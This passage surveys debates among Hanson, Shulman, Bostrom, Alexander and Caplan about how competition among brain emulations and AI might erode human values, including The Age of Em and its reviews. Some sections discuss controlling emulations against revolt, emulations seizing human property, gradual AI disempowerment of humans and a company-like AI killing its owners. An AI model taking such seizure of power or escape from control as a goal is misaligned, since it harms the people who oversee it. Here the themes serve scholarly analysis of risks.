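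Hanson answered the next day in "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He argued that hunters would have found farming life repugnant, and farmers would have felt the same about industrial life, but the groups that adopted the new ways displaced the others. People with ordinary personalities had lived in poor societies that accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of unproductive elderly people, and most of those societies were not totalitarian. He thought our attitude to death was a luxury of being rich.

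He also listed ways to prevent revolts without slavery. Owners could fit bodies with devices that track and disable them, like those some people install in their cars. They could introduce better ems gradually, and avoid housing copies in the same place if they will become obsolete at the same time. Lenders could train members of a clan in several trades, so that one new programming language would not make them all obsolete. They could choose ems who had not revolted even in simulated tests, or have other copies of the same mind own the hardware and "pull the plug".

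Hanson acknowledged that some owners might have to promise ems a retirement, perhaps immortality in a cheap, slow virtual reality. But he added that em cultures that could avoid such promises and still have only rare revolts would have a substantial competitive advantage. This implies that competition would tend to eliminate retirement, the kindest of the arrangements he listed.

Hanson's historical examples show that people can get used to terrible conditions, but not that they reliably submit to them. In 1994 he himself named slaves among the groups that have rebelled, and advised against treating uploads as property. He also pointed out that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, because the two groups live mixed together and the survivors would fear being next. Copies of Alice who expect to be deleted on Friday have less reason for that fear.

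Shulman accepted that Hanson's methods could work and had discussed two of them himself, but they never settled whether such control could also produce a singleton.

### What selection makes agents want

Hanson tried to describe the effects of selection more precisely in "Evolved Desires", on 5 December. He thought that if no singleton formed, people could learn what future creatures will want by studying selection, and that forecasting the future is very hard without knowing this.

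Robin Hanson concluded that emulations, or "ems", might be very patient. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so sexual reproduction favors parents who value resources for the next generation half as much as resources for themselves. Over ten generations, this compounds to valuing resources 1,024 times less. Ems would copy themselves whole, so they would not discount the future for this reason, and a lineage of them could plan much further ahead than a human family.

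He also expected them to ignore some risks and fear others. Suppose, for illustration, that a gamble has an even chance of tripling the copies involved or cutting them to a tenth, while a safe option increases them by 20%. Much depends on whether the copies gamble separately or all together:

| What a large lineage does | Change in one round | Typical result after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy takes its own gamble | × 1.55 | about 6,400 times as many copies |
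| All copies share one gamble | × 3 or × 0.1 | about six millionths of the original number |
| All copies take the safe option | × 1.2 | 38 times as many copies |

When the copies gamble separately, many of them disappear but the lineage flourishes, whereas when they gamble together, a tripling does not make up for a crash to a tenth, since 3 × 0.1 is only 0.3. Hanson therefore expected evolved creatures to be terrified of global catastrophes and indifferent to contests between members of one lineage. This gave him another reason to think ems would become casual about death. In 1994 he had compared losing a short-lived copy to being too drunk to remember a party.

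The general rule uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. If a lineage grows by the factors r₁, r₂ and so on, then:

ln(r₁ × r₂ × … × r_N) = ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_N

Over many independent rounds, the creatures that come to dominate act as if they were maximizing the expected logarithm of growth in each round. In the table, this expected logarithm is −0.60 for the shared gamble and 0.18 for the safe option.

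Shulman disagreed about the largest conflicts. He thought that a lineage that cared about its total success would value a 1% chance of winning the whole solar system as highly as a guaranteed hundredth of it, and so would be much readier to fight than a lineage with logarithmic preferences. The latter would refuse the gamble, because losing everything is infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale. Hanson answered that he saw no obvious reason for evolution to produce creatures focused on a final outcome, and that even such creatures would have to be fairly sure that no later conflict could wipe them out.

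Yudkowsky accepted the mathematics for repeated, independent gambles but denied that it showed what the creatures would ultimately value. An agent that wants as many copies as possible in the end will be as cautious in each round as one that values the logarithm of that number for its own sake. Selection therefore favors neither, which limits how much competition can shape terminal values. An em that works hard so that its lineage can one day listen to music will do as well as one that loves work, as long as it keeps putting off the music.

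### Why counting lives favors Hanson's future

Hanson and Yudkowsky reacted so differently to this future that a commenter on "Singletons Rule OK", apparently Shulman, looked for a moral disagreement between them. To the commenter, Hanson seemed closer to total utilitarianism, which judges a world by the total welfare of everyone in it, and Yudkowsky to average utilitarianism, which divides that total by the number of people. The commenter thought a singleton would probably limit population, so a competitive future might contain more people over time even if the race to colonize the universe wasted much of it.

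An invented example shows how much this matters when the same hardware can run a few rich ems or many poor ones:

| Population | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 comfortable ems | 50 | 50,000 | 50 |
| 100,000 poor ems whose lives are just worth living | 2 | 200,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 ems whose lives are slightly worse than nothing | −1 | −100,000 | −1 |

Because ems are cheap, Hanson's future would contain a great many of them. On the total view, this gives it an enormous advantage, provided their lives are good at all. The average view, oddly, implies that adding ems with a welfare of 40 to a population averaging 50 makes things worse, even though the added ems are very glad to be alive and have hurt nobody.

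It is hard to tell whether a poor em's life would be good or bad on balance. Hanson relied on the ems' own judgment, since they would agree to make copies only if they expected the copies to find life worth living. But competition favors ems who agree to be copied. After enough rounds of copying, nearly all ems would consent to almost any life, so an outsider could learn little from their consent about how good that life was.

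Hanson also told Shulman that possible people, if they could take part in a deal, would "prefer a chance at a short life over no life at all". Shulman replied that they could not take part, and that Hanson himself had recommended in an earlier post that people who already exist and have power make deals with each other rather than sacrifices for powerless groups such as future generations. Hanson then appealed to the interests of existing people, saying that anyone who could save some capital would benefit enormously from unrestrained em growth.

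The commenter noticed two more differences. Hanson disliked the idea of happy slaves who want to serve, calling them "zombies", but seemed more comfortable with minds obsessed with copying themselves. The commenter saw no clear reason to rank the two differently if satisfied preferences are what count. Yudkowsky also seemed to expect his moral views to change with further thought. The commenter thought this favored a singleton, because a singleton can dissolve itself, while nobody can recall a wave of colonists. However, a bad singleton might not choose to dissolve itself.

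Hanson disputed the diagnosis. He said he had only been expressing "mild horror" at talk that might encourage total war, not stating a moral position.

### A rich world with nobody in it

A world whose inhabitants have no experiences has no value on either the total or the average view. Bostrom (2004) had already described in *The Future of Human Evolution* how competition among ems might lead to such a world.

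In his example, ems learn to separate parts of their minds and trade them. An em that needs arithmetic only for its accounts buys time on a specialist arithmetic module. It hires another module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to make decisions about its life. Some ems prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and fall behind. In the end, vast organizations may contain brilliant components but no complete minds. The society is very rich, but there is "nobody there to benefit from it". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a place a Disneyland without children.

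In another scenario, the workers are still conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work that slightly improves some measure of output. Humor, love, games and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom considered the hope that fun would survive because it is useful for showing off. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and people may be witty or musical for similar reasons. But ems would not need to attract mates to reproduce. They could also hire auditors to verify their abilities, just as banks today judge customers' wealth by their financial statements rather than their wristwatches. And some displays use a lot of resources but are worthless in themselves, so even if ems did show off, they might do it in ways that have no other value.

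He used the two scenarios to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution will continue to go well because it has so far, and he did not predict either one. His examples depend on uncertain engineering, since the best workers might need all the parts of a human mind together.

Hanson's 1994 forecast stops at about the point where Bostrom's first scenario begins. Hanson wrote that the upload era would end once people could split "partials" from minds or substantially modify minds, and that what came next would be very hard to predict. His ems are complete human minds, so they are conscious if copying preserves consciousness. Hanson could be right about the first stage and Bostrom about the next. Their views on the second scenario were already similar, because Hanson expected ems to give up unprofitable pleasures.

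Bostrom thought only a singleton could reliably prevent such outcomes, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing complete minds. A country that tried this alone would fall behind its rivals, like the lineage growing at 9%. He also doubted that individuals would protect the good life with their own money. Their values might change, stronger agents might rob them, and each might leave it to others to pay for a distant future that everybody wanted.

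People who enjoy life might also survive on a shrinking share of the world's wealth, as Hanson hoped "ancients" would. Bostrom thought even this would be a disaster because of what else the lost resources could have made possible. Hanson was content with a small, secure share for people like us, because he expected the poor majority to find their own lives worthwhile.

### Ems who die for one another

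Shulman followed his 2008 posts with *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a paper about ems who would not mind eviction. He defined a superorganism as a group of related ems who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A superorganism can avoid fatigue by saving a worker at its most alert, copying that state whenever a short task arrives and deleting the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity several times over. The group could also try thousands of teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest. Ems who cared about their own survival would object to both practices.

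At subsistence wages, these advantages are decisive. Suppose an ordinary em produces just enough to pay a hardware rent of 100, and a member of a superorganism produces 110 on the same machine. The superorganism can offer more than 100 in rent, which the ordinary em can't match, so the ordinary em loses the machine.

Some people today might already accept being deleted as emulations. Shulman cited a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveler survives. Other people might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death, especially if copies could take over their projects.

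Superorganisms could also prevent value drift by regularly replacing each working copy with a fresh copy of the same saved mind, before its loyalties had time to change. A government could staff its police and army this way, either to enforce a liberal constitution or to make a dictatorship permanent. Rival superorganisms might set up joint inspection teams to enforce treaties, and eventually combine into a singleton.

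Shulman thought a singleton formed by emulations would be a catastrophe if it had bad values, but he also saw it as an opportunity, because without any singleton, competition might force every group to adopt risky changes to its members' minds. Keeping each lineage's values fixed would not help, because competition would still decide which lineages survived. He recommended choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, so that any singleton they formed would be closer to human values.

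After readers remarked on his silence, Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that evolution and business have both produced strong loyalty in small groups and much weaker loyalty in large ones, so a firm, for example, is more united than a nation. This pattern would be surprising if sharing values were easy and always useful.

He thought the drawbacks would be large for ems too. Workers become good at different jobs by changing in different ways, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A clan that keeps returning to one saved copy would lose much of that learning and so innovate less. Evolution has also had a long time to adapt human minds to working in loyal teams, so pushing loyalty further would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

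Hanson argued in *Shulman On Superorgs* that ems could get most of the benefits through property, contracts and trade. An em could agree before copying itself that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay. Ems would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from other clans, so applying the same rules within a clan would take little extra effort. He conceded that selection would somewhat favor ems who accept such deals peacefully, and that em organizations might be somewhat larger than human ones. But he saw no reason to expect them to grow to the size of a civilization.

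This is a strong reply to the claim that superorganisms lead naturally to a singleton, but a weaker one to Shulman's original question about the Alices. A contract usually works because a person who breaks it has something to lose, and an em facing deletion does not. If such contracts hold, it will be because selection has favored ems who do not much mind being deleted, which makes them partly like the members of Shulman's superorganisms.

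### From ems to the whole economy

Alexander had been reading Nick Land, *Superintelligence* and Allen Ginsberg's poem about the god Moloch, and in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) he applied the pessimistic argument to competition of every kind. He described a trap that arises whenever competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice pull ahead, and the rest have to copy them or disappear.

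Suppose that all emulations work 15 hours a day and spend an hour on music. If one gives up music to work 16 hours, it can pay about 7% more for hardware. Rents then rise, and the others have to give up music too, even if they still like it. They all end up working longer, and nobody is better off except perhaps the owner of the hardware.

Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and cooperation had protected people from the worst of these traps, and that technology could remove some of that protection. Like Bostrom, he doubted that one well-governed society could hold out against unrestrained rivals. He hoped for a "Gardener", a power devoted to human values and strong enough to stop the competition. This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a Friendly AI.

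One reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, found this too pessimistic because it seemed to assume that people are completely selfish. It argued that kindness may still win if they are only 95% selfish. This is plausible for people, who can put a little of their effort into making and enforcing good rules. Among ems, selection would act on generosity itself. Generosity could survive if generous ems made better partners, but a generous lineage that gained nothing from its kindness would dwindle.

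A decade later, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) made a similar argument about AI, without ems. It argued that even incremental progress could end in catastrophe, without a takeover or hostile AIs, by wearing away human influence over the systems that run society. Economies and governments have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once machines can fill these roles better, a firm or country that insists on human involvement may fall behind one that does not. The paper called for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and new research into how people could strengthen their influence.

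This version doesn't depend on ems being possible or on poor workers agreeing to make copies. It also casts doubt on Hanson's hope that humans could live on their investments, because the institutions that protect those investments might stop responding to humans.

The main objection is that AI progress might stall while humans are losing their power. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) argues that such scenarios assume AI will keep improving without interruption during that time. Building better AI takes chip factories, reliable electricity, investors and paying customers, and a society in which people are losing their incomes and their say in government might fail to provide some of them.

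How much this helps depends on when the interruption comes. If turmoil stopped AI progress early, people would still be doing enough of the work to have some bargaining power. Later, AI systems might be running the chip factories and power stations themselves, so turmoil among humans would no longer slow them down much.

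## The reception of The Age of Em in 2016

Hanson had set out his ideas about ems in papers and blog posts for two decades before Oxford University Press published them as a book, *The Age of Em*, in June 2016. The book describes ems' cities, jobs, love affairs and swear words. People who had argued about changing values in general now had a specific future to accept or reject. Much of the argument took place on personal blogs, as activity on LessWrong was near its lowest that year.

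### The forecast and how sure Hanson was of it

Hanson thought that building AI from scratch was very hard, and that people would first learn to scan and emulate brains, in about a century. Most of these emulations, or ems, would be copies of a small number of very productive people. Many would run a thousand times as fast as a human brain and earn close to a subsistence wage. Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on the blog Bayesian Investor (2016), asked whether that meant 1% or 50% above subsistence, and Hanson guessed that 10% would be typical. Biological humans would live far from the em cities, comfortably retired on their investments. The era would last only a year or two by the calendar, but a fast em would experience one or two thousand years in that time.

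The book assumes that the economy doubles every month. One of Hanson's clues was a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in 33 days. In a review on Econlib, Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expected zoning rules, scarce materials and tasks that ems do badly to slow growth, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's present growth rate. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that similar obstacles had delayed farming and industry without stopping them. The speed matters to the argument about values because it affects how soon ems could turn themselves into something else.

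Hanson put the chance that events would match his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. But he expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his main assumptions held, and to at least 10% whether they held or not. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, explained the method in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*. At each step Hanson picks the likeliest option, or the simplest if several seem equally likely, and fits the choices together into one consistent picture. Suppose, for illustration, that such a picture has twenty independent details and each is 70% likely. About fourteen of them should turn out right, but the chance that all twenty do is:

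0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008

Sandberg thought Hanson had done too little to persuade readers that brain emulation was possible at all. He also wanted people to look for the smallest changes to the assumptions that would transform the outcome, and asked what it would take to make ems' lives precious.

### Through the eyes of an em

Hanson wrote that he was describing what would probably happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, regardless of what he might hope or fear. He accepted that people who wanted to prevent the em future might be staying true to their core values, but he urged them first to look at it "from the point of view of its typical residents", to learn what ems enjoy and take pride in, and to consider how ems would criticize our era.

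Ems would never be hungry, dirty or ill, and they could furnish their virtual homes with any luxury they liked. They would also work most of the time and think about death in unfamiliar ways. In *Book Review*, which he posted on Slate Star Codex on 28 May 2016, Alexander explained how an em might retire. Suppose a year of computing at normal speed costs $100 and the em has saved only $10. In a safe bond that pays 1% a year, the $10 earns 10 cents, which is enough to rent a thousandth of the computer. With savings S, interest rate r and full-speed cost C, the em can run forever at the speed:

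s = rS / C = (0.01 × 10) / 100 = 0.001

For a retired em running at a thousandth of normal speed, one week of experience takes about 19 calendar years, and the whole age of em passes in what feels like nine to eighteen hours. Alexander expected a war to destroy the data center within what the retiree would experience as a few minutes.

His 1% is very cautious for an economy that doubles every month. If the savings grew as fast as the economy and hardware cost the same as before, the $10 would earn another $10 in the first month, more than the $8.33 that a month at full speed costs. At that rate, a human with $10,000 in shares would have about $41 million after a year.

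Alexander also described a way for copies to pool their savings. With the same figures, a thousand copies could save $10 each. When they retired, one of them, chosen at random, would keep all $10,000, and the other 999 would vanish. At a 1% return, the survivor would have exactly the $100 a year it needs to live at full speed. Anyone with ordinary feelings about death would see this as a 99.9% chance of dying, but an em that regarded the other copies as itself might consider it a good pension.

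An employer could give one em a holiday every day, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work the copies for 24 hours and then delete them. The copies would remember a life of constant holidays and start work cheerfully, even though 99.9% of the ems would be working at any given moment.

This makes Hanson's test hard to apply. Asking the residents about their lives is a sensible check on an outsider's prejudices, but these copies' employer has chosen what they remember. They would sincerely describe a delightful life, even though most of them will never have another holiday.

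### Provincial values

Alexander liked the book and recommended it, but one common attitude to the future infuriated him. Some people reason that because their ancestors would have been wrong to disapprove of racial equality and secularism, they should approve in advance of whatever their descendants come to value. Alexander thought this approval was empty because such people imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. He remembered a science fiction story about a fairly ordinary future in which rape was legal and people regarded opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were angry with the author for even imagining such a future.

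He argued that asking how much to worry about value drift makes sense only for values that really do violate ours. He thought Hanson deserved credit for describing a future that would upset even people who say such things don't upset them, but was less sure that Hanson deserved credit for not being upset. The em world has little crime, plenty of food and full employment, but so does the world of *Brave New World*, which readers are supposed to find horrifying.

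Alexander agreed with Hanson that our traditionalist ancestors would have been as horrified by us as some of us would be by ems. He also admitted that a utilitarian would find it hard to object to ems who are happy to work eighteen hours a day because the economy selected people who feel that way. He then asked whether someone could call their own values "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them "even unto the gates of Hell".

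Alexander accepted the parity argument's comparison between past and future but took no comfort in it. Nobody needs a neutral point of view to prefer a world with friendship and leisure. But a horrified ancestor could have said the same about us with equal justice, and an em would have no reason to be persuaded. Hanson had conceded nearly as much when he wrote that readers who reject the em future may be true to their core values. He hoped that they would reconsider after a closer look, but Alexander had looked closely and still objected.

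### From tired workers to an economy without people

Alexander did not expect ems to remain as human as Hanson described them. The book allows for small changes to em minds, and suggests that ems may suppress their sexuality because sex takes time and they don't need it to reproduce. Alexander, a psychiatrist, pointed out that a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expected ems' sexuality to be suppressed "about ten minutes" after the age of em began.

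Stimulants would come next. Today they can damage a patient's health or cause addiction, but an em has no body to harm, and its owner can restore a damaged mind from a backup. Engineers could also apply the effect to only one part of the brain. Alexander worried that workers would become unable to let their minds wander. He mentioned a song by Zack Davis about an em that drafts contracts and starts to think about philosophy. Alexander thought its employer would simply increase the dose instead of deleting it.

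The change that disturbed Alexander most was direct control of the brain's reward center, often called wireheading. He argued that ems who controlled their own reward centers would have no further use for leisure. If their bosses had that control, the ems would be worse off than slaves, who can at least hate their work. Alexander noticed that Hanson's book never used the word "wireheading".

He placed these changes on a spectrum that runs from the present world, through ems with some leisure and then ems with none, to the Ascended Economy. The Ascended Economy, an idea he drew from the writer Nick Land, is one that keeps growing after it has stopped serving any human purpose.

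Alexander's example was a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to feed, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customer is a mother who drives her child to soccer practice. An algorithm then replaces the inventor, robots replace the workers and a program replaces the chief executive, each time because it is more profitable. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Such an economy could build mines, railways and spaceships forever without benefiting anyone.

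Alexander saw "almost no interesting difference" between an ascended economy and a world of thoroughly modified ems. His argument doesn't support so strong a claim. If the ems are conscious, it matters a great deal whether they are in bliss or in pain, and Alexander half admitted this when he compared the kinder version to a universe full of pleasure and nothing else. Sandberg also took the idea of an ascended economy seriously, and thought it could be far more terrifying than a world of poor ems. He linked it to Bostrom's scenarios in which competition destroys whatever gives human life its value, and added that economists did not yet have good tools for analyzing such a future.

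### Where would the customers go?

Many readers of the review asked how an economy could lose its customers, and Alexander tried to answer them in *Ascended Economy?*. He imagined one company that buys steel to make mining robots and another that buys mining robots to make steel. The two could trade with each other until they had covered the universe in steel and robots.

He then gave a reason to doubt this would happen. The first companies must sell to people, and the next ones sell to those companies, so demand always leads back to what somebody wants. Ownership also leads back to people. A closed loop could form by accident, but nobody would have a reason to pay for one. This was a substantial retreat from the review, in which he had called the removal of humans "the natural end of the economic system".

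The remaining danger was that the original purpose might get lost along a very long chain of companies. If each of a hundred companies served the purpose it was given with 99% accuracy, and the errors multiplied, the last would serve only about 37% of the original purpose (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). These numbers are only illustrative, but Alexander also gave real examples of trade drifting away from anyone's needs. Two pricing programs had reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. Investors were considering floating platforms halfway between New York and London to trade a fraction of a second ahead of their rivals.

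In the comments on Caplan's review, a reader asked what ems would be producing so much of. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling and similar things. Ems would therefore spend their lives making the hardware they live on, which is very close to Alexander's loop of steel and robots, except that this loop would sustain somebody's life. Whether it is pointless depends on whether those lives are good, so Alexander's case against the em economy needs his claim that competition would strip them of everything worthwhile.

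In his follow-up post, Alexander also raised a problem that remains even if people own everything. Governments restrain companies with rules, and companies look for loopholes. He imagined a ride-hailing service that runs as a program, takes payment in digital currency and rents its own computers. A government could arrest the programmer, but to close the service it would have to arrest every driver and passenger. If such companies became more intelligent than people, regulating them would be the same problem as making AI friendly. A company told to maximize shareholder value might do so even if it killed the shareholders.

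Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would emerge from some laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. He thought Hanson's own assumptions led to the Ascended Economy once one stopped assuming that the workers would be recognizably human.

### Hanson defends the workers

Hanson was pleased with Alexander's review. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he noted that Alexander accepted nearly all the book's claims about what would happen if cheap ems arrived. They disagreed about how likely ems were and how valuable their civilization would be, and Hanson said he had less expertise on both subjects.

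Hanson thought Alexander shared the tastes of our hunter-gatherer ancestors, who prized leisure over work, and so could not see people absorbed in their work as human or as having any value. He found this funny coming from a man with a demanding full-time job who wrote long essays in his spare time. He suggested that an em economy would have demand for many copies of Alexander, "pretty much just as he is".

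Hanson also defended the habits that Alexander expected employers to remove. He argued that breaks make people more productive, and that people whose minds wander may notice a problem or an opportunity they would miss while concentrating. People who focus only on their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help people build them. Hanson expected ems to repair and reuse these habits rather than start from scratch, because the habits arose by helping our ancestors compete.

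The evidence about breaks applies well to ordinary workers. According to *The Age of Em*, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores 1% a minute, so people need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day. But an employer of ems can replace a tired copy with a fresh one, as Shulman had noted in 2010. The employer then benefits from the original's rest without giving the copy any. Hanson expected many copies to last only about an hour, which is too short to need a break.

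A reader of Hanson's post described the pressure to alter ems further. If somebody altered an em to do the same work with 10% less computing power, it could pay 5% of its wages to the researchers who altered it and still undercut its rivals and take over a whole industry. Researchers would therefore have a strong reason to look for such changes. The reader also couldn't see why ems would have any free time unless somebody was willing to pay for it.

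How soon the researchers would succeed is uncertain. According to McCluskey, Hanson expected human minds to remain too opaque for drastic redesign for a long time, and modest changes to at most double an em's IQ. Alexander thought progress would be fast because scientists could experiment on thousands of copies, restore any they damaged, and, working at a thousand times human speed, do 83 years of research in a month.

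Hanson wrote that he could not see thoughtless workers being the most productive "in the early em era", but he did not offer "any long term assurances" and called it "quite reasonable" to worry that the gains would come with losses. His reply is a fair answer to the charge that ems would lose their humanity in ten minutes. But it hardly addresses Alexander's larger argument about where competition leads in the end, and "early" may not mean much when the whole era lasts a year or two.

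Hanson also overstated how much the dispute was about leisure. The inventor and workers in Alexander's battery company are busy, but nobody in the later company wants anything beyond its profits. A psychiatrist who works all weekend because patients need help still has a purpose beyond profit. If employers could produce the same effort with a reward switch, they might not care whether that purpose survived.

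### Caplan and the people in the machine

Caplan's main complaint was that Hanson took for granted in the book that ems are as human as we are. Caplan himself doubted that a simulation would be conscious at all. Hanson had said he was leaving questions about consciousness aside, but he called ems the reader's "descendants" and, by Caplan's estimate in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, gave biological humans about 2% of the book. Caplan thought a writer with no opinion on whether ems are conscious would have divided the space about equally between ems and humans.

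Hanson replied that very little happens to biological humans during the em era. Caplan found this bizarre, since by Hanson's own account they become fabulously rich almost overnight. In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* he asked how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would become of religion. He also complained that Hanson kept presenting the em world favorably and then, when challenged, said he was only describing it. The charge has some force. A forecaster doesn't have to tell readers whose point of view to take, but might need to in order to be understood.

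Caplan also objected that even conscious ems would not be much like us. He argued that if employers can copy anyone, they will choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who live to serve. In *Robin's Turing Test* he added that docile slaves are more profitable than defiant ones because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. He expected people to care less about ems than about animals, and to treat them more like characters in a video game.

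Hanson pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and remained recognizably human. He also argued that torture and threats are poor ways to get creative or careful work. Caplan answered that Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution and quickly built a bomb. He thought research on motivation mostly covers workers who can quit, so we can learn little from it about those who can't.

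Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages, and Caplan judged 80% of the claims on them wrong. Hanson counted again in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* and found 63% wrong by Caplan's standards, or 31% if one set aside the belief that ems would be like robots. He asked Caplan to name any group of highly productive workers who had no real personality and never disagreed with one another, because the most productive people Hanson knew were nothing like that.

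This is useful evidence about which humans a company would scan first. It also supports Hanson's reply to Alexander, with the same limit, because no employer today can edit a worker's mind or delete a worker who complains. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also argued that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will.

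In the same post, Hanson wrote that Caplan and Alexander both expected competition to "devolve into hell" unless something like strong moral feeling held it back. Alexander's fears didn't surprise him, but hearing something similar from Caplan, a libertarian economist, did. The hell Caplan expected was narrower, since he thought biological humans would do very well as long as AIs were docile. He hoped the age of em would come.

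Caplan thought, however, that if ems were psychologically human, they would probably turn on us. He estimated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the risk would be around 40% per calendar year. That would require about a hundred generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). At a thousand times human speed and 25 years to a generation, a year contains only forty, so the risk is about 18%. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" of safety rather than a promise, and he did not dispute the calculation.

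### Two, five and 4.9

Caplan also asked Hanson to rate some futures from 0, for hell, to 10, for paradise, in a short post on Econlib (2016). Hanson had wanted critics to judge his forecasts and leave his values out of it, as he explained in *My Questions For Bryan*, but he answered. Caplan published the ratings in another Econlib post (2016):

| Future | Hanson's rating |
|---|---|
| Humans never develop ems or any other AI, and eventually die out naturally | 2 |
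| Civilization reaches the em era and has a decent chance of continuing | 5 |
| The same, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

On this scale, never reaching the em era is thirty times as bad as losing every biological human soon after it begins. Caplan was appalled and said that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite number of ems would not make up for it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew.

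Hanson replied that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 was a huge harm, because the total value of the future is huge. He also mocked the idea that only creatures with a lot of oxygen atoms can be conscious or matter morally. He has a point if ems are people, since their deaths and pleasures should then count too. But if Caplan is right that ems feel nothing, the last future in the table contains no conscious experience, and 4.9 is absurdly high.

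Hanson's rating of 5 has a weakness even for someone who believes ems are conscious. He gave it because reaching the em stage offers a decent chance of continuing further, so most of the value must lie in whatever comes after a year or two of ems. He had told Caplan that he could say little about what comes then. Alexander's fear about the long run, which Hanson called reasonable, concerns that same period.

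### The minds that came first

*The Age of Em* dismisses a sudden intelligence explosion as a comic-book scenario in which a genius AI in a villain's laboratory invents super-weapons and takes over the world. Alexander was a little offended. He thought such an explosion was no stranger than a civilization that turns from humans to ems in a year or two, and that Hanson had weak evidence that ems would come first.

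Hanson had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, getting all the way there would take 200 to 400 years. In published surveys, AI researchers predicted dates less than fifty years away, but Hanson trusted his informal conversations more. Alexander complained that Hanson had not applied the same caution to brain emulation, where he relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and, as far as Alexander could tell, had not asked any neuroscientists.

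Alexander also did not accept Hanson's claim that extra money for AI research would make little difference. Hanson based this claim on a study of crop yields and government spending on agricultural research. Alexander thought private research money often has a much larger effect.

Alexander also argued that engineers usually build a machine that does a job before they can copy the living thing that does it. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the first airplane didn't flap its wings. In 2016 AI programs could already beat chess grandmasters, while researchers were still struggling to simulate a tiny worm with a few hundred neurons. Alexander suspected that Hanson gave ems the central role because they make better characters. He observed that *Star Wars* put human pilots in its starfighters for the same reason, although real military aircraft were already starting to fly without them.

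Alexander was right that AI would come before brain emulation. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Alexander's own forecast has been less accurate, because he expected superintelligence to emerge suddenly from a laboratory before an economy could form around AI. More than a billion people now use AI, and companies have been building businesses on it for years.

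Much of the argument about values does not depend on ems. Sandberg had pointed out that labor anyone can copy would transform the economy whether it came from brain scans or from AI. The conditions that worried Alexander also apply to AI, since a company can run as many copies as it has hardware for and choose the version that does the most work for the least money.

Hanson's best reason for reassurance does not apply to AI. He expected ems to keep breaks, love and wandering minds because human brains come with them and are hard to redesign. An AI never needed sleep or holidays, and its makers shape its behavior through training from the start. Because it learns from a vast amount of human writing, it may pick up more of our interests than Alexander's "totally inhuman" AI would have. But Hanson's advice to look at the future through its residents' eyes assumes that the residents have experiences,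 which is much less certain for an AI than for a copied person.

### What Alexander would accept

Alexander returned to the question on 22 January 2024 in *Should The Future Be Human?*, without assuming that ems would come first. He was responding to a story about the Google cofounder Larry Page, who had reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander could side with either man, depending on what humanity's successors were like.

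In the happy version of Alexander's story, AIs have recognizable hopes and dreams. They live peacefully beside humans for a while, then settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. Their art may be as far beyond us as *Ulysses* is beyond a caveman, but it is still art. In the unhappy version, a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips without feeling anything. Alexander expected something in between, and mentioned the Ascended Economy as a less extreme form of the unhappy version.

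He hoped that any successors would be conscious, though he wasn't sure that useful intelligence needs consciousness. He would be more willing to accept them if they were clearly separate individuals rather than a hive mind. He also wanted them to have art, philosophy and curiosity. He noted that even a paperclip maximizer has a use for physics, but music may be an accident of how human brains work, and an AI built solely for one goal might have no music.

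Hanson's ems would meet some of these conditions. They would be conscious if a copied brain is, and at first they would still like music. But they would be less distinct as individuals. In his 2016 review, Alexander imagined a copy of Elon Musk going to a bar with a friend who is another copy, where the bartender, also a copy, already knows what they want to drink.

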